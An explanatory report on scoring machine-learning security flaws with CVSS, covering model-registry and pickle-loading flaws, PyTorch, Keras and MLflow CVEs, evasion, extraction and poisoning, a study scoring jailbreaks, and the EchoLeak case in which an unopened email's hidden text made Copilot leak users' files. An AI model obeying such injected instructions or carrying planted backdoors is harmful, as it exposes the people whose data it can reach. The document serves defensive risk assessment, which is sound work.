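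Constants such as 8.22 come from fitting the CVSS formula to severity ratings and have no meaning of their own. FIRST's working group gave real vulnerabilities metric values and severity bands, then worked with the accountancy firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its results roughly matched the bands. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination of metric values that its members considered "high" can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. A gap of a few tenths between two findings is therefore a poor reason to fix one before the other.

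### Scoring the bank's two findings

An attack on the registry works over a network without a login, succeeds every time and needs no help from anyone, which determines the first four metrics. Confidentiality and Integrity are High because the attacker can read and change everything on the server. Availability is also High because the attacker can overwrite all the models, leaving the registry with no usable ones to supply.

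For unsafe loading, the vulnerable component is the code on the serving machine that opens pickle files. Attack Vector is Local because the attacker relies on someone else to load a doctored file. User Interaction is Required because the serving system loads only versions that a data scientist has approved. Once the code opens the file, the attacker can run any command on the machine, so the confidentiality, integrity and availability impacts are all High.

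| Step | Registry flaw | Unsafe loading |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability metrics | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R |
| Scope and impact metrics | S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H | S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H |
| ISS | 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.9148 | 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.9148 |
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873 | 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873 |
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887 | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835 |
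| Sum | 9.760 | 7.708 |
| Base score | 9.8 (critical) | 7.8 (high) |

The two findings have the same impact, so the whole two-point gap comes from how easy they are to exploit. The gap also depends on how the bank runs its pipeline. If the bank automated the approval of new models, nobody would have to act before the serving machine loaded a doctored file, so User Interaction would become None and the score would rise from 7.8 to 8.4.

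Unsafe loading gets "PR:N" because Privileges Required concerns rights on the vulnerable component, and the attacker needs none on the serving machine. FIRST says the value is usually None for flaws in programs that read files, such as PDF readers. The attacker does need a registry account or another flaw to put a file in the registry, but that is a separate step in the attack, and the team has to account for it elsewhere.

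### Adjusting the scores for the bank

The bank can take account of its firewall with the environmental metrics, which replace any base value with one that fits its own systems. It can also rate how much it needs confidentiality, integrity and availability on each system, with weights of 1.5 for High, 1 for Medium and 0.5 for Low. The formula multiplies each impact by the matching requirement (CR, IR or AR) and caps the result:

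```
Modified ISS = min(1 − (1 − CR × C) × (1 − IR × I) × (1 − AR × A), 0.915)
```

The rest of the calculation follows the base formula, except that when Scope is Changed, the last term of the impact formula becomes 3.25 × (Modified ISS × 0.9731 − 0.02)^13.

Suppose attackers can reach the registry only from an adjacent network. The team adds MAV:A (Modified Attack Vector: Adjacent) to the vector, and 0.62 replaces 0.85 in the exploitability calculation:

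```
8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.835
5.873 + 2.835 = 8.708, which rounds up to 8.8
```

Changing the registry flaw's Attack Vector from Network to Adjacent would lower its score from 9.8 to 8.8, and its rating from "critical" to "high", but the bank can't justify that change yet. According to FIRST, Attack Vector stays at Network even if the attacker has to be inside the corporate network. Adjacent is for attacks that must come from the same local subnet or from a restricted administrative zone. The bank's firewall blocks connections from the internet, but any office laptop can connect to the registry. To claim 8.8, the bank would have to move the registry to a restricted segment that only the training cluster, the serving machine and a few administrators can reach.

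FIRST's MySQL example looks more lenient, because there it was enough that nobody could reach the database's network from the internet. The stricter reading is safer for the bank, since an outsider who takes over one employee's laptop is already past the firewall.

Rating the registry's integrity requirement as High does not change its score, because with all three impacts at High, the impact sub-score is already 0.9148, just below the cap. Lower requirements do reduce the score. For the isolated practice copy of the registry, the team could set all three requirements to Low and the attack vector to Adjacent, which gives 6.9. That is still "medium", although an attacker there could damage only made-up payments.

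The temporal metrics in version 3.1 are multipliers. Exploit Code Maturity ranges from 0.91, where no attack code exists, to 1. Remediation Level ranges from 0.95, where the vendor has released a fix, to 1, and Report Confidence ranges from 0.92 to 1. Even at their lowest, they would together reduce the registry flaw's score only from 9.8 to 7.8. The reduction for an official fix also applies to users who haven't installed it, so the lower score doesn't mean the team's own server is safer.

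### What version 4.0 changed

In version 3.1, High Attack Complexity could mean that the attacker had to defeat a defence, or that the attack worked only under certain circumstances, such as two operations happening in the right order. Version 4.0 keeps Attack Complexity for defences and adds a metric, Attack Requirements (AT), for circumstances. *Prioritizing patching*, from the security company Sophos, describes the three values that User Interaction now has. "Passive" applies when a user triggers the attack in the course of normal work, and "Active" applies when the user has to take a deliberate step, such as importing the attacker's file.

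CVSS version 4.0 removes the Scope metric. Analysts using Scope had to make a difficult judgement about where one component's authority ended, and then recorded only the worse of the impacts on the two sides of that boundary. Version 4.0 instead has three impact metrics for the vulnerable system (VC, VI and VA) and three for any subsequent systems that the attack harms (SC, SI and SA).

Version 4.0 also drops the formula and instead scores groups of equivalent vectors, using what CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes as six equivalence sets. One set combines Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction, and another combines Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements. The other four cover harm to the vulnerable system, harm to subsequent systems, how far exploitation has progressed, and the user's security requirements. Each set has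 two or three levels. A vector's levels in the six sets form its MacroVector, and a published table gives a score for each MacroVector. A vector that is less severe than the worst in its group may score a few tenths of a point lower.

In version 4.0, the registry flaw's vector is AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N, followed by VC:H/VI:H/VA:H for impacts on the registry server and SC:N/SI:N/SA:N for impacts on subsequent systems. The flaw is at the most severe level in every set except harm to subsequent systems, where it is at the least severe. A base score leaves the threat and environmental metrics blank, and the version 4.0 edition of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies the worst case for those. The resulting score is 9.3. CVE Program's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the official record of a flaw in the machine-learning library PyTorch, lists the same vector and score.

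By contrast, the score for unsafe loading rises from 7.8 in version 3.1 to 8.4 in version 4.0 if the data scientist's interaction counts as Active, or 8.5 if it counts as Passive. The gap between the bank's two findings shrinks from 2 points to less than 1, although neither flaw has changed. A list that mixes the two versions can therefore put flaws in the wrong order, so the team should convert every vector to one version before sorting.

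CVSS version 4.0 offers a better way to record the link between the two findings. The registry's vendor would leave the subsequent-system impacts at None, but the bank can set all three to High in its environmental metrics to reflect the danger to its serving machine. This raises the score from 9.3 to 10.

### Real flaws in machine-learning software

Pickle's dangers are well known, and PyTorch's `weights_only` option is supposed to load only a model's parameters and refuse any code. CVE-2025-32434 let an attacker run commands even with that option on. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 9.8 under CVSS 3.1, with the same vector as the bank's registry flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the NVD's sub-scores of 3.9 for exploitability and 5.9 for impact, which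 match the calculation above.

Keras, another machine-learning library, had a similar flaw, but the vendor and the NVD disagreed on its score. An attacker could edit the configuration file inside a Keras model archive so that loading the model ran functions of the attacker's choice, even in Keras's "safe mode". The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) lists versions from 3.0.0 up to, but not including, 3.8.0 as affected. Google, which supplied the score for the CVE, rated the flaw 7.3, according to the NVD's *CVE-2025-1550 Detail*. The NVD's own analysts gave it 9.8, according to *CVE-2025-1550* from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

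Google used CVSS version 4.0 and the NVD used version 3.1, but the difference in version explains little of the gap between their scores. Translating Google's choices as closely as possible into version 3.1 gives about 7.5. Google assumed a local attack that requires low privileges, particular circumstances and a deliberate action by a user. The NVD assumed an attack over the network that requires none of these.

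Google's reading is closer to FIRST's guidance on malicious files. The NVD's reading makes sense for a website that automatically opens models uploaded by strangers, and such a website could be a reasonable worst case for a library. The bank doesn't run one, so it should start from its own vector for unsafe loading and treat 9.8 as a warning about what would happen if it ever accepted uploads.

The registry tool MLflow has had several flaws that resemble the bank's. NVD's *CVE-2026-2651 Detail* (2026) describes one in which an attacker could overwrite other users' files because MLflow didn't check permissions on certain uploads. It lists the possible consequences as "model supply chain poisoning" and code execution when somebody loads a compromised model. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-2651* scores the flaw 9.0 under version 3.0, which uses the same base formula as 3.1. That score assumes Scope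 is Changed, which is an uncertain judgement. With Scope Unchanged, the flaw would score 8.0.

That flaw exists only if the administrator has turned on `--serve-artifacts` mode. FIRST tells analysts to assume the vulnerable configuration, so the base score is the same for users who never turned it on. The bank's team has to check its own setting. It should also confirm the fixed version with the MLflow project, because the CVE description names 3.10.0 as the fixed release but lists versions up to 3.10.1.dev0, a later development build, as vulnerable.

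A more recent MLflow flaw, CVE-2026-79721, lets an attacker run code without using pickle. The AI security company HiddenLayer explains in *Arbitrary Code Execution via Attacker-Controlled loader_module* (2026) that every MLflow model comes with a settings file, which can name a Python module for MLflow to import. If the attacker supplies both the settings file and the module, Python runs the attacker's code during the import, before MLflow starts loading the model. The flaw dates back to version 0.0.1. If the bank used MLflow, it would have to both store its parameters in a safer file format and control who can publish models.

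| CVE and tool | Scored by | CVSS version | Exploitability part of the vector | Impacts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434, PyTorch | GitHub | 4.0 | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N | All High on the vulnerable system, all None on subsequent systems | 9.3 |
| CVE-2025-32434, PyTorch | NVD | 3.1 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | All High, Scope Unchanged | 9.8 |
| CVE-2025-1550, Keras | Google | 4.0 | AV:L/AC:L/AT:P/PR:L/UI:A | All High on the vulnerable system and on subsequent systems | 7.3 |
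| CVE-2025-1550, Keras | NVD | 3.1 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | All High, Scope Unchanged | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-2651, MLflow | Score listed by Exploit Intel | 3.0 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:R | All High, Scope Changed | 9.0 |
| CVE-2026-79721, MLflow | HiddenLayer | 4.0 | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:L/UI:P | All High on the vulnerable system, all None on subsequent systems | 8.6 |

All these entries concern an attacker who tampers with a model, but the scorers disagreed on whether that is a network attack and whether it needs a user's help. The bank should therefore read the vector before comparing a published score with its own.

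Sometimes a vendor doesn't accept that there is a flaw to score. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes another way around PyTorch's `weights_only` option. A doctored file gives a data size far larger than its actual contents, which makes PyTorch read and write beyond the memory it has set aside. Cherny, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, reported this in December 2025, and the vendor closed the report as out of scope in January 2026.

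In the same article, Cherny describes a flaw in NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for building language models. NeMo automatically ran any Python code bundled with a model from the public repository Hugging Face. NVIDIA accepted Cherny's report of this flaw, which became CVE-2025-33236, with a score of 7.8. Cherny gives no CVE number or score for the PyTorch problem, so a team that relied on CVE lists could easily miss it. This account comes from the finder, and Cato sells security products, but the bank can protect itself at little expense by loading models in an isolated environment, as Cherny recommends.

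### When a CVE has no score

The NVD is now less likely to supply a missing score. NIST added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before. A backlog had been growing since early 2024, and in April 2026 NIST moved all the CVEs in it from before March 2026 to a category called "Not Scheduled", which it will work through only as resources allow. It also stopped routinely re-analysing CVEs that change after it scores them. A missing NVD score in late 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how serious a flaw is.

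The NVD also hasn't provided its own CVSS version 4.0 scores for the PyTorch and Keras flaws. Its pages for them show scores from GitHub and Google instead.

If the NVD has no score, the team should look in the CVE record for one from the numbering authority. The record may also include an assessment from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. For the MLflow upload flaw, CISA found that demonstration attack code existed, that attackers couldn't easily automate the whole attack, and that a successful attacker would gain total control, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026). The finding of total control supports rating all three impacts High, although CISA's findings aren't CVSS metrics. The team can also email NIST to request a score for a particular CVE, though NIST doesn't promise a date.

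In the meantime, the team can work out a score itself. NVD's *CVE-2026-2635 Detail* (2026) describes a default password in an MLflow configuration file. Remote attackers can use it to log in and run code as the administrator. Suppose the team had only this description. The attack is remote, so Attack Vector is Network (AV:N). A known password works every time, so Attack Complexity is Low. Privileges Required is None, FIRST's usual value for hard-coded passwords, and User Interaction is None because no other user has to do anything. An administrator can read, change or delete everything, so all three impacts are High. If the team treats Scope as Unchanged, the vector is the same as for the bank's registry flaw, and the score is 9.8.

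Some descriptions are too vague to score precisely. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) reports a flaw that lets attackers run code without logging in, but only with the rights of the service account. The harm depends on what that account can access. The vendor would have to assume a reasonable worst case for the base score, while the bank can set its environmental metrics according to the account's actual permissions.

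The team should mark any score it calculates itself as provisional, store the vector with it, and recheck it when an official score appears. Leaving the score blank is riskier than entering a rough estimate, because many spreadsheets and dashboards sort blanks to the bottom, below minor flaws.

### What a 9.8 leaves out

The registry flaw's score of 9.8 is close to the maximum, but it covers only part of the damage an attacker could do. An intruder could replace the fraud model with one that approves every payment from a particular gang's merchants. The new model would then make decisions about cards and shops across the country, far beyond the registry server. Integrity would be High, with a weight of 0.56, but the rating would be the same if the registry held a model that sorted photographs.

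Suppose another flaw let an attacker overwrite models but not read them or take the registry offline. Its base score would be 7.5, because two of the three impacts would be None. The bank could sensibly raise that to 9.3 by rating integrity as High in its environmental metrics. A quietly altered model might do more harm than a day without the registry, when the serving machine could keep using the model it had already loaded. Version 4.0's subsequent-system metrics can cover the serving machine but not the harm to a customer whose card the altered model wrongly declines.

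The score also stops being useful once the bank has patched the server. The flaw disappears from the scanner's results, but an altered model would stay in service until the next weekly version replaced it. Going back to an older version would help only if the intruder hadn't altered it too. So after patching, the team should check each stored model against a fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file's contents) that the training job recorded somewhere the registry's users can't change.

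## Scoring attacks on the trained model with CVSS

Evasion, extraction and poisoning have no CVE entries at the bank, so the team has to score them itself. FIRST wrote the eight base metrics with software flaws in mind, and several have more than one reasonable value when the target is a trained model. The table shows one defensible set of values for attacks in which a customer attempts evasion with a payment card, a merchant extracts the model through the scoring API, and a merchant poisons the training data with false fraud reports.

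| Metric | Evasion | Extraction | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Network | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Low, though High is arguable | Low | High |
| Privileges Required | Low | Low | Low |
| User Interaction | None | None | None |
| Scope | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | None | High | None |
| Integrity | High | None | High |
| Availability | None | None | None |
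| Exploitability sub-score | 2.835 (1.620 if complexity is High) | 2.835 | 1.620 |
| Impact | 3.595 | 3.595 | 3.595 |
| Base score | 6.5 (5.3 if complexity is High) | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The evasion vector is AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N. All three attacks are rated "medium", well below the registry flaw at 9.8 and unsafe loading at 7.8. But choosing another equally reasonable value for a single metric can move any of the three scores by two points.

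### How hard the attack is

Attack Vector is the easiest metric to fill in. Payments, API queries and fraud reports all reach the bank over a network, even when the customer is standing in a shop. The choice is harder for models that take input from the physical world through sensors. None of the four values fits an attack in which someone puts a sticker on a road sign so that a car's camera misreads it, because the attacker has no network connection to the car, can't run anything on it and never touches it.

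Attack Complexity is harder to score. According to FIRST, it is Low if the attacker "can expect repeatable success", and High if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control and takes measurable effort to prepare or carry out. Complexity is Low if six small payments get past the classifier every time. High is the better score if the attack works three times in ten, or if the thief has to train a stand-in model first. FIRST doesn't give a success rate that separates Low from High.

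Extraction fits the descriptions of both Low and High attack complexity. Sending tens of thousands of queries takes measurable effort, but a merchant who does so can be fairly sure of getting a usable copy. The team chose Low; High would reduce the score to 5.3. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker already knows about a product's standard defences, such as rate limits, so a query limit doesn't decide between the two ratings. Any stricter limit the bank sets belongs in the environmental metrics.

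Poisoning fits a High rating for Attack Complexity because the merchant's false reports have to pass the bank's data checks, arrive before the weekly retraining, and outweigh honest records of similar payments.

Privileges Required is Low for a customer, who has an ordinary user's right to submit payments. Low also seems right for a thief with a stolen card number, since the bank accepts the payment only because it takes the thief for the cardholder. None is arguable in that case and would raise the evasion score to 7.5. For poisoning, the value depends on the route. An attack by a data engineer who alters the stored records directly requires High privileges but has Low complexity, so it scores 4.9. The merchant's route scores 5.3, although the engineer is more likely to succeed.

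The team set User Interaction to Required for unsafe loading because a data scientist has to approve each model. A poisoned model needs the same approval before it can score a live payment, but the table lists None for poisoning because the harm to the model is complete when training ends, before anyone approves it. An analyst who scored the harm to live payments instead would choose Required, and the poisoning score would drop to 4.8.

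### What counts as harm to a model

FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information. Evasion changes none of the bank's stored information, including the model file, and the details of each payment are true. Only the fraud score is wrong, so the team has to count that score as information whose integrity matters.

The team then has to decide how much integrity the bank has lost. Low is for limited changes, and a single £150 payment seems to qualify, which would lower the evasion score to 4.3. The team chose High because the method it found works on card after card. FIRST's definition of Availability supports this kind of reasoning, since it allows High for a flaw that leaks a little memory each time and eventually brings the service down. Its definition of Integrity has no similar provision for small harms that add up.

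Extraction is harder to score because the merchant has a right to see each fraud score it receives, and FIRST counts only what an attacker gains beyond existing access. On a strict reading, the merchant gains nothing, so all three impacts are None and the base score is 0. On a looser reading, the fraud scores together give the merchant a copy of a model the bank meant to keep secret. The loss of confidentiality is then Low if the copy is rough (base score 4.3), or High if it is good enough for planning evasions (6.5). An intruder who steals the model file from the registry also causes a High loss, though that copy is exact.

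Availability concerns whether a service runs. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) gives the example of an attacker who alters or deletes every page on a web server. This affects only Integrity, because the server still works but sends the wrong content. By the same logic, a poisoned classifier that blocked half of all legitimate payments would score None for Availability, even though cardholders would think the bank's system was down.

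Unchanged is the safer value for Scope, which depends on whether the classifier marks a boundary between two security authorities. FIRST has in mind mechanisms, such as an operating system, that control access to things like files and memory, whereas the classifier only estimates how suspicious a payment is. The cardholder's loss doesn't change the Scope either, because FIRST doesn't regard users as components. If the classifier were treated as such a boundary because it decides which payments get through, Scope would be Changed and the score for evasion would rise to 7.7.

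Depending on how an analyst combines these arguable choices, evasion could score anywhere from 3.1 ("low") to 8.6 ("high"). The bank's team should explain each disputed value in a sentence beside it, so that the next person to score the finding knows why it got 6.5.

### One vector for two different attacks

If the team rates the complexity of evasion as High, evasion has the same vector as poisoning, AV:N/AC:H/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N, and both score 5.3. The scores are equal even though a successful evasion changes only one decision and successful poisoning can affect every later decision the model makes. If the team rates the complexity of evasion as Low, evasion scores higher than poisoning, even though it targets a single payment rather than the whole model.

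The environmental metrics don't distinguish the two cases. They let the bank record how much it needs the classifier's integrity, but the classifier is the same in both, so rating that requirement as High raises both scores from 5.3 to 7.1.

The bank could adopt its own rule that a single wrong decision is a Low loss of integrity and a change to the model is a High one. Evasion would then score 4.3 and poisoning 5.3, which is a more sensible order. But the rule ignores repetition, so a gang that uses one trick to pass thousands of payments would get the same 4.3 as a thief who uses it once. Other organisations' scores also wouldn't follow the rule.

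### A trial on 56 attacks against language models

The most thorough attempt to apply CVSS to attacks on models is *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* by Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), published in IEEE Access in 2025. They collected 56 attacks on language models from the research literature, eight in each of seven classes. Two of the classes are white-box jailbreaks, which require access to the model's internals, and black-box jailbreaks, which require only the ability to send the model text. Another is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the model will read. The rest are evasion, extraction, membership inference and poisoning.

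Three language-model systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) scored each attack with CVSS 3.1 and three other general-purpose schemes. The researchers averaged the answers for each metric and reviewed the reasoning. Some of their corrections were clearly right. Llama had marked User Interaction as Required for black-box jailbreaks because the attacker interacts with the model, but the metric concerns only people other than the attacker. Another correction was less convincing, because it came from a leading question. GPT-4o had rated white-box jailbreaks as affecting only confidentiality, and it changed its answer when the researchers asked whether attacks that manipulate gradients don't also target integrity, even though calculating a gradient doesn't alter the model.

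To validate the method, the same systems scored nine CVEs that human analysts had already scored. Seven of the nine CVSS vectors matched the analysts' exactly. In one of the other two, the systems chose None instead of High for Privileges Required, which raises the score from 7.2 to 9.8. The CVEs were between five and ten years old, so the systems may have seen the official scores in their training data. Most of the 56 attacks had no published scores to recall, so the match is weak evidence that the new scores are right.

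The scores were rather uniform. Attack Vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and Availability was None for all 56. Privileges Required was None for 49 and User Interaction was None for 50. Attack Complexity was the only metric that took both values in every class, with 27 attacks rated High and 29 Low.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan used entropy to measure how much the attacks in each class vary on a CVSS metric. Entropy is zero if all the attacks in a class have the same value. For a metric with two values, it reaches a maximum of 1 bit when the class divides evenly. Four of the seven classes divided five to three on Attack Complexity, which gives 0.95 bits, and four had zero entropy on Scope. They concluded that existing scoring systems are inadequate for such attacks because the scores barely distinguish one attack from another.

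Four of the study's printed scores don't follow from their vectors, so anyone who quotes individual scores should recalculate them first. Two black-box jailbreaks share a vector with the easiest-to-exploit value for each of the four exploitability metrics, Changed for Scope, Low for Confidentiality, and None for Integrity and Availability. Both have a printed score of 7.2, but the formula gives 5.8. The score would be 7.2 if Integrity were Low, so the error may be in either the vector or the score. A third black-box jailbreak has a printed score of 5.4 and should have 3.7, and a white-box one has 7.1 and should have 7.5. The next table uses recalculated scores throughout.

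| Class of attack | Attack Complexity (High / Low) | Range of scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreaks | 5 / 3 | 6.9 to 8.5 | 7.8 |
| Black-box jailbreaks | 1 / 7 | 3.7 to 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Prompt injection | 5 / 3 | 5.9 to 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Evasion | 3 / 5 | 5.9 to 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Extraction | 5 / 3 | 6.8 to 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Membership inference | 2 / 6 | 6.8 to 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Poisoning | 6 / 2 | 5.3 to 9.3 | 7.2 |

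Similar scores within a class aren't necessarily a fault in CVSS, because the researchers grouped the attacks by purpose and members of a class ought to resemble each other. Eight SQL injection flaws in eight websites would probably have similar CVSS vectors too. The study has no comparison group of ordinary flaws, so it can't show that attacks on models are unusually hard to tell apart.

The scores also vary more than the conclusion suggests, from 3.7 to 9.3. The class averages range from 6.5 to 8.2, although averages of CVSS scores are only a rough guide. Even a metric that never changes within this collection can be useful outside it. For example, Attack Vector separates the findings in the bank's list, which contains both evasion (Network) and unsafe loading (Local).

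The bank should be more concerned that CVSS scores membership inference higher than extraction, with averages of 8.2 and 7.5. The researchers themselves judge extraction to be slightly more harmful, since it yields the data itself and not just the fact that a record was in the training set. All attacks in both classes are rated High for Confidentiality, and membership inference scores higher only because more of its attacks have Low complexity. High seems too high a rating for an attack that reveals one fact about one record, at least where the fact isn't sensitive. With Low for Confidentiality and Unchanged for Scope, the easier membership inference attacks would score 5.3 instead of 8.6.

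Similar mismatches occur across classes. An attack that misleads a text classifier by flipping letters in a word has the same vector and score of 7.5 as one that makes a language model ignore its instructions. Whether the two attacks should get the same score depends on what the models are used for, which a base score can't reflect.

The extraction figures are of little use for the bank's own finding because all eight examples in that class recover training data, personal details or prompts, and none produces a working copy of a model. One of the eight, on leaks of personal information, also appears in the membership inference class.

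### Properties that no base metric records

Several facts that would matter a great deal to the bank have no place in a base vector.

| Property | Example at the bank | Nearest thing in CVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | One evasion works nine times in ten, another once in ten | Attack Complexity, which has only two values |
| Number of queries | Copying the model takes 2,000 queries or 200,000 | Attack Complexity again |
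| Knowledge of the model | One evasion needs the model's gradient, another only approvals and refusals | Nothing, because analysts assume that the attacker knows the target well |
| Persistence after retraining | False fraud reports stay in the training data and influence next week's model too | Nothing for integrity, where the metric covers the amount of harm but not how long it lasts |
| Transfer to other models | An evasion that a gang developed against another bank's classifier also works here | Nothing |
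| Lack of a patch | Retraining stops one evasion and leaves others | Remediation Level, a temporal metric |

The success rate matters most when an attacker can easily retry. If an attack works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Mansour Bahar and Wazan make the same point about jailbreaks, which may fail on a single query but succeed over several. A merchant who tests the scoring API can retry with little effort or expense. A card thief often can't, because the bank may block the card after the first refusal. CVSS cannot record this difference.

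Their study also shows how the assumption about the attacker's knowledge can mislead. A white-box attack needs the model's parameters, but six of the eight white-box jailbreaks are scored None for Privileges Required, which is fair for a model that anyone can download. The bank keeps its parameters in an internal registry, so an attacker would first need an account or have to exploit the registry flaw. If the team reused one of these vectors unchanged, the score would leave out the hardest step of the attack.

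The Remediation Level metric leaves the CVSS score unchanged when no fix is available. A software flaw whose fix is due tomorrow therefore gets the same score as a weakness that every classifier shares and no vendor can remove.

The bank can record these properties itself. FIRST's guide describes a standard way to add metrics to a vector while keeping the official ones, and suggests it for fields such as privacy, safety and health care. A measured success rate and a query count would be good metrics to add, as long as the team keeps them out of the official score. Other groups have designed whole scoring systems for machine learning.

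### EchoLeak, where CVSS works better

The case for using CVSS is strongest when an attack on a model breaks a boundary that a product was supposed to keep. EchoLeak was a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search a user's emails and documents. According to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, the research group Aim Labs found that text from outside an organisation could make Copilot leak anything it could access, including OneDrive files and Teams messages. A social media post on Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* describes how an unopened email could cause such a leak. When the user later asks Copilot a routine question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material.

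Microsoft scored the vulnerability 9.3, or "critical", in the official CVE record, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces. The exploitability part of the vector is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, and the other values are Scope Changed, Confidentiality High, Integrity Low and Availability None. Most of these values are easy to defend. Anyone can send an email, so the attack works over a network and needs no privileges. The harm is a leak of confidential files, which is what the Confidentiality metric is for. The bank, by contrast, had to stretch the definition of integrity to count a wrong fraud score as a loss of it.

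Analysts can still score the same vulnerability differently. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a score of 7.5 from the NVD, which chose Unchanged for Scope and None for Integrity. Changing Scope alone would raise the score to 8.6, and adding Microsoft's Low integrity impact would raise it to 9.3. Presumably Microsoft reasoned that Copilot exposed data belonging to other systems, while the NVD treated the assistant and the data as parts of one system.

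User Interaction is also debatable, though both scorers chose None. The attack is widely called "zero-click", and the victim doesn't click on anything. But if the user has to ask Copilot a question before the email does any harm, that is arguably an action by somebody other than the attacker. Choosing Required would reduce Microsoft's score to 8.2. Version 4.0's "Passive" value would suit the case well, because asking Copilot a question is part of normal work.

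These disputes are ordinary, like the one between Google and the NVD over Keras. An administrator can read the two vectors, see where they differ and decide which better fits how the organisation uses Copilot. The administrator can also put EchoLeak in the same queue as a leaking database and compare them using the same CVSS metrics.

However, a shared vector can hide differences between prompt injections. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes a later injection flaw in Copilot with the same vector and the same score of 9.3. The scores don't measure how reliably each attack worked, or whether a small change in wording could bring it back after the fix.

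The 9.3 score depends far more on the product than on the language model inside it. If the same model had no access to anybody's files, the same hidden instructions might produce nothing worse than a silly answer. This suggests that the bank should ask what each model can read and do before scoring an attack on it. A fraud classifier, for example, can only return a number, and the harm comes from the payment system that acts on that number.

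### When a model's behaviour qualifies for a CVE

EchoLeak has a CVE, but a thief's tactic of splitting up a payment will never get one because of how the CVE Program defines a vulnerability. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026, require a vulnerability to threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, or to let somebody violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.

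Under the rules, a numbering authority must not grant or refuse an identifier solely because a product uses machine learning. It should normally assign one whether or not a fix exists. If the supplier accepts that its product has a vulnerability, other numbering authorities should agree. In EchoLeak's case, the supplier, Microsoft, assigned the identifier itself. If a case is still unclear after an honest effort to decide, the authority should lean towards assigning an identifier.

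Under a more specific rule, evading a detection technique that is "inherently imperfect" shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability. A fraud classifier is such a technique, since everyone who runs one expects it to miss some fraud, so getting six small payments past it because they happen to look normal would not qualify. There are exceptions for a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and for a specific flaw in an implementation. For example, if a vendor's classifier skips its checks whenever the merchant's name contains a certain character, that is a specific flaw the vendor can fix, and it could well qualify.

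Even a serious and specific flaw in the bank's classifier wouldn't get a CVE, because the bank built the model for itself and numbering authorities shouldn't assign CVE identifiers for products that were never publicly available. A scanner that works from CVE lists will therefore never report such a flaw, so the team has to enter its findings about the model by hand.

The rule relevant to poisoning covers products that somebody has modified to make them malicious, for example by adding a backdoor. Numbering authorities may treat these as vulnerabilities but don't have to. If an attacker poisoned a model that many companies download, an identifier would help those companies find and remove the file.

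NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a narrower view than the rules require. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is unique to this model, so that an identifier would help users fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both questions for extraction, membership inference and evasion, because any model that people can query freely is open to these attacks and a CVE for each one would repeat a known fact. It makes one exception, for deliberate poisoning that plants a backdoor in a particular set of weights.

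NVIDIA compares the model to a database under SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault lies with the application that passes on an attacker's commands. The comparison works well for extraction, because the bank could limit queries or stop returning exact scores. It is less convincing for evasion and prompt injection, because the application's developer may be unable to repair the fault. A developer can reliably separate commands from data in a database query, but no filter reliably separates deceptive payments from honest ones, or hidden instructions from ordinary text.

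NVIDIA also describes CVEs as a way to track fixable weaknesses, but the rules don't require a fix to be available. NVIDIA's argument about usefulness is stronger, because a CVE that amounted to "classifiers can be fooled" would give the bank nothing to install, check or switch off.

The CVE Program seems to be moving in a similar direction. *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describes a draft playbook from the program's AI working group on when flaws in AI products should get identifiers. The playbook focuses on unsafe model loading and prompt injection, and the group stressed that most problems arise in applications, not models. What qualifies for an identifier could still change, because the rules require the program to consider an update if a consensus forms around a new vulnerability-like issue.

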